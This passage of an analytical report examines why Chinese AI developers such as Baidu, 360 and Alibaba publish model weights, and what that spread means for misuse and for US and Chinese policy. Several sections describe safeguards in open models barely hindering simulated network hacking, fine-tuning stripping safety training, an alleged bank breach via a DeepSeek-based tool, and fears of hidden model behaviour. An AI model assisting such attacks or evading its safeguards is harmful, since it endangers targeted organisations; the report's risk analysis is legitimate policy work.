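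Size also affects the choice, and companies in the middle have the most reason to publish their models. A small company has few products that would benefit from a better model, so it prefers to collect fees. A company that owned nearly all the relevant products would do most of the improving itself and gain little from outsiders' work.

The benefit depends on outsiders doing more work when a strong model becomes available. Habibi tested this with Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023, comparing about 6,400 language-model researchers with 4,800 programmers in other fields. The researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and period. The increase in public code contributions was clear only among academics. Habibi doesn't claim to have isolated LLaMA's effect, because so much else was happening in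 AI that spring.

Baidu behaved roughly as this theory predicts. It kept its models closed while Li believed ERNIE was well ahead of open models, and began publishing models once DeepSeek had removed that lead. It also published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview when Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it in coding. Keeping ERNIE 5.0 closed fits the theory if Baidu thought it had a lead again, but a simpler rule of selling the biggest model and publishing the smaller ones would explain that decision just as well. 360's decision is easier to explain, since its 7-billion-parameter model had no lead to protect. The theory captures less of Alibaba's position, because in Habibi's model a company earns nothing from hosting a model it has published.

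Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, allow for income from related services. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, scoring each model's openness, counting how many developers built on it each month, and estimating what the owner gained. The short-term benefits were less than half the immediate costs. Jamison and Yu conclude that owners publish mainly to benefit in the long term, as developers build on a model, the owner learns from their work, and the next model improves and attracts more developers.

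Of the four owners analysed separately, only Qwen's had a statistically clear short-term return. That fits a company that sells cloud computing alongside its free models. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to rule out a return of zero.

The long-term gain is much less certain than the headline result suggests. Jamison and Yu do not observe it, but assume that owners choose the most profitable degree of openness and calculate how large the future gain must be to justify that choice. If a company published its models by mistake, this method would count the mistake as evidence of a future gain. The calculation also assumes that each developer who adopts a model is worth 2.5 units to the model's owner in the short term, but produces an estimate of 0.03. Jamison and Yu say that repeating the calculation with the new figure until the assumed and estimated values agree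 gives unstable results.

Their data also don't cover the decision Baidu faced in 2025 about whether to publish its model weights. Every model in the study already had public weights, so the differences in openness come from things like licence terms and how much the owner disclosed about the training data. Neither Baidu nor 360 is in the sample. Li's explanation to investors matches the first step of the process Jamison and Yu describe, in which openness brings in more users. When Campbell asked him why Baidu publishes its models, Li did not mention whether those users have helped Baidu build a better ERNIE.

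## What did the outcome mean for the spread of capable models?

Since 24 November 2026, anyone has been able to download ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, and Baidu can't withdraw the copies. If somebody uses a private copy to commit fraud, Baidu will probably never know. Researchers use the term "proliferation" for the spread of capable models to users the developer can no longer monitor, restrict or cut off. Proliferation increased greatly in the two years after Li and Zhou's dispute, although neither had argued about it.

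### What a developer gives up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards trained into the model.

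AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks, and their safeguards hardly interfered. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

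Open models trail closed ones by months, and AISI describes that gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The lead that Li saw as a commercial advantage is therefore also a small safety margin.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, tried to add to that margin in August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai spent that time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners and then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks is enough to fix some known flaws, but many organisations take much longer to update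 their systems.

There may already be a serious case of misuse. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could not have noticed the misuse or cut off access if the attacker ran a private copy. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own paid service, the case has much less to do with published weights.

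Hardware limits the danger somewhat. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity. He adds that an attacker also needs expertise, and that the best-known discoveries of software flaws using AI came from skilled people with a lot of computing power. But attackers can rent computing power, and smaller models keep improving.

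### What openness offers in return

AISI lists several benefits of open models. A hospital or bank can run one without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't alter or retire that copy. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Open models also protect users from losing access when a supplier cuts them off. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, the same month Li called open models an intelligence tax. Chinese programmers switched to open models, at that time mostly Meta's, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). With the closed models Li preferred, they would have relied on Baidu or another Chinese company, which could also change its terms.

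Outside inspection is a weaker argument for open models than for ordinary open-source software, because nobody can read a model's parameters the way they read code. A harmful tendency could therefore go unnoticed through years of public access. Outsiders can still test how an open model behaves, look inside it with research tools and publish what they find. They have fewer ways to do this with a closed model.

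### Misuse was missing from the 2024 exchange

In the published accounts of their speeches, Li and Zhou argued about quality, cost and revenue. Neither raised misuse or loss of control as a reason to keep models closed or to publish them. Li mentioned safety training in July 2024, but only as work a company would have to do itself after downloading a model. Zhou's closest remark to a safety argument was that large models shouldn't belong to a few companies, which is a worry about concentrated power.

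A few weeks earlier, in March 2024, Zhou attended China's annual political meetings as a member of the national advisory body and told *China Daily* that the government should regulate AI security. He warned that criminals could use AI to make more convincing deepfakes for fraud, and that AI could become a weapon against a country's political and security systems. He proposed national security standards for large models and evaluations to prevent misuse.

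Zhou does not appear to have connected these proposals with his defence of open models. The two fit together awkwardly, because an evaluation tests the model a developer is about to release, but in Boston Zhou was urging companies to download such models and change them. Testing the original against a standard would provide little information about the altered copies. Stricter security rules would also probably have brought business to 360.

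### What Chinese experts and officials said

The risk was already a public topic in Beijing. Three prominent figures discussed it at an event in late March 2024, translated for the newsletter ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the government, thought China should encourage open source. He said people who intend harm will find a way with open or closed models, so the important task is to build a system that stops abuse of any technology. This doesn't answer the worry, since an open model may still make the harm easier.

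Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said open models were easier to check and that every model should pass a safety certification before release. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, tied openness to a company's market position. He agreed with the computer scientist Harry Shum, who had said earlier that the leading company won't publish its models, while those in third or fourth place might.

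An expert draft of a Chinese AI law, also from March 2024, would have exempted some open-source models from many legal duties, according to Bit Wise, but the draft had no official standing. The exemption would also have depended on the definition of open source, which is disputed.

Zheng and Li (2025) took a middle position in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They warned that malicious users could extract sensitive information from open models or use them to produce disinformation. They listed monopoly, secrecy and dependence on one supplier as drawbacks of closed models. They wanted the government to guard against the worst risks while leaving each developer to choose. They did not discuss the fact that nobody can recall a published model.

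By 2026, Chinese scholars were discussing that problem directly. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control there:

- **Basic technology:** developers would register it with the regulator and publish it.
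- **Frontier technology:** developers would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- **Technology central to national security:** developers would in principle not publish it at all.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid developers to publish any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. GLM-5.3 would presumably fall under that ban. Outside China, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favours levels of release over a choice between open and closed. It recommends that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows they can control the risks.

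Official policy is less settled. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, which some observers took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi also called for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry talked to leading Chinese companies that month about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. As of mid-August, no such limits had become law.

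China's government has reasons to tolerate the risk. Cheung and Wang explain that officials, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. Webster adds that Chinese developers trail American ones, so officials may expect dangerous surprises to happen in the United States first. That warning would give them time to stop a release, but it wouldn't help with models already online.

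### How far the models have spread

Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. By the middle of that year, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). In March 2026, a US congressional commission also put the number of Qwen derivatives above 100,000. Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen.

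These figures measure activity on one website. An automated system may download the same model many times, and the figures miss copies that companies pass to partners. The House Homeland Security Committee, which obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, concluded that American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

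### The American argument over restrictions

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned this spread into a political dispute in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had considered requiring American companies that use Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on business use.

That November, the House committee argued in detail for action, comparing the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committee fears the same dependence on AI models. It says Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, and that some have begun to demand separate agreements from large commercial users.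 It also warns that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

Accusations of copying added to the pressure. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had rejected such charges in July and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

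Much of the American technology industry opposed restrictions. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fear of a Chinese backdoor a misconception, because users download the models and can set their own guardrails. Shao and Graylin also point out that data stays in the United States when an American company hosts the model. This addresses the worry about leaks, but any hidden behaviour would still come with the weights.

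Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia gains from any model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. The rule isn't perfect, since OpenAI signed the letter.

Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, he argued that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This objection is strong because a ban could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers but would leave the weights online for everyone else.

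Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign would take years even in the best case. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said this would work only if China took part. Zhou Hongyi and Zhang Hongjiang had asked for something similar in March 2024.

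By mid-October the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on its export blacklist over distillation (Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). It was using narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule may slow the development of future Chinese models, but it can't affect copies that people already have. Khawam sees this as a limit of export controls generally (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

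### Did the 2024 dispute cause any of this?

Zhou's side did well in the market, but there is little sign that his argument persuaded anyone. If it had, closed developers should have begun publishing their best models in the months after April 2024, but Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu all kept theirs closed that year. They changed course in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Robin Li credited DeepSeek, as did Li Zixuan, a Zhipu product director quoted by Cheung and Wang. Li Zixuan said Zhipu's leaders had learned from R1 that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. He also said a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, where "people just don't accept your API".

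Competition after R1 therefore explains these reversals much better than the debate does. It doesn't explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek published their models, since Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023 and DeepSeek made R1 itself. ByteDance has still kept its main Doubao models closed. Its Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, so the company had less need of the attention that openness brings.

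The House committee sees a deliberate state strategy, while Shao and Graylin say companies were adapting to a shortage of advanced chips. The order of events supports Shao and Graylin's account of how the 2025 wave began, because the State Council's "AI+" plan, which promised to help developing countries build up their AI, came out in August 2025, after the releases by DeepSeek, Baidu and Moonshot. But official support for open source goes back to at least 2017, and the state may matter more now. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, then chose to publish the larger Qwen 3.8 Max in July. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, reports the analyst Ben Thompson's theory that Xi's speech influenced the decision. Alibaba also had a commercial motive, since it followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from companies that host its model.

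Baidu's change of policy probably did little to spread capable models. When Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had been free to download for five months, and by the time of ERNIE 5.5, anyone who wanted a stronger open model could already get Kimi K3.1 Pro.
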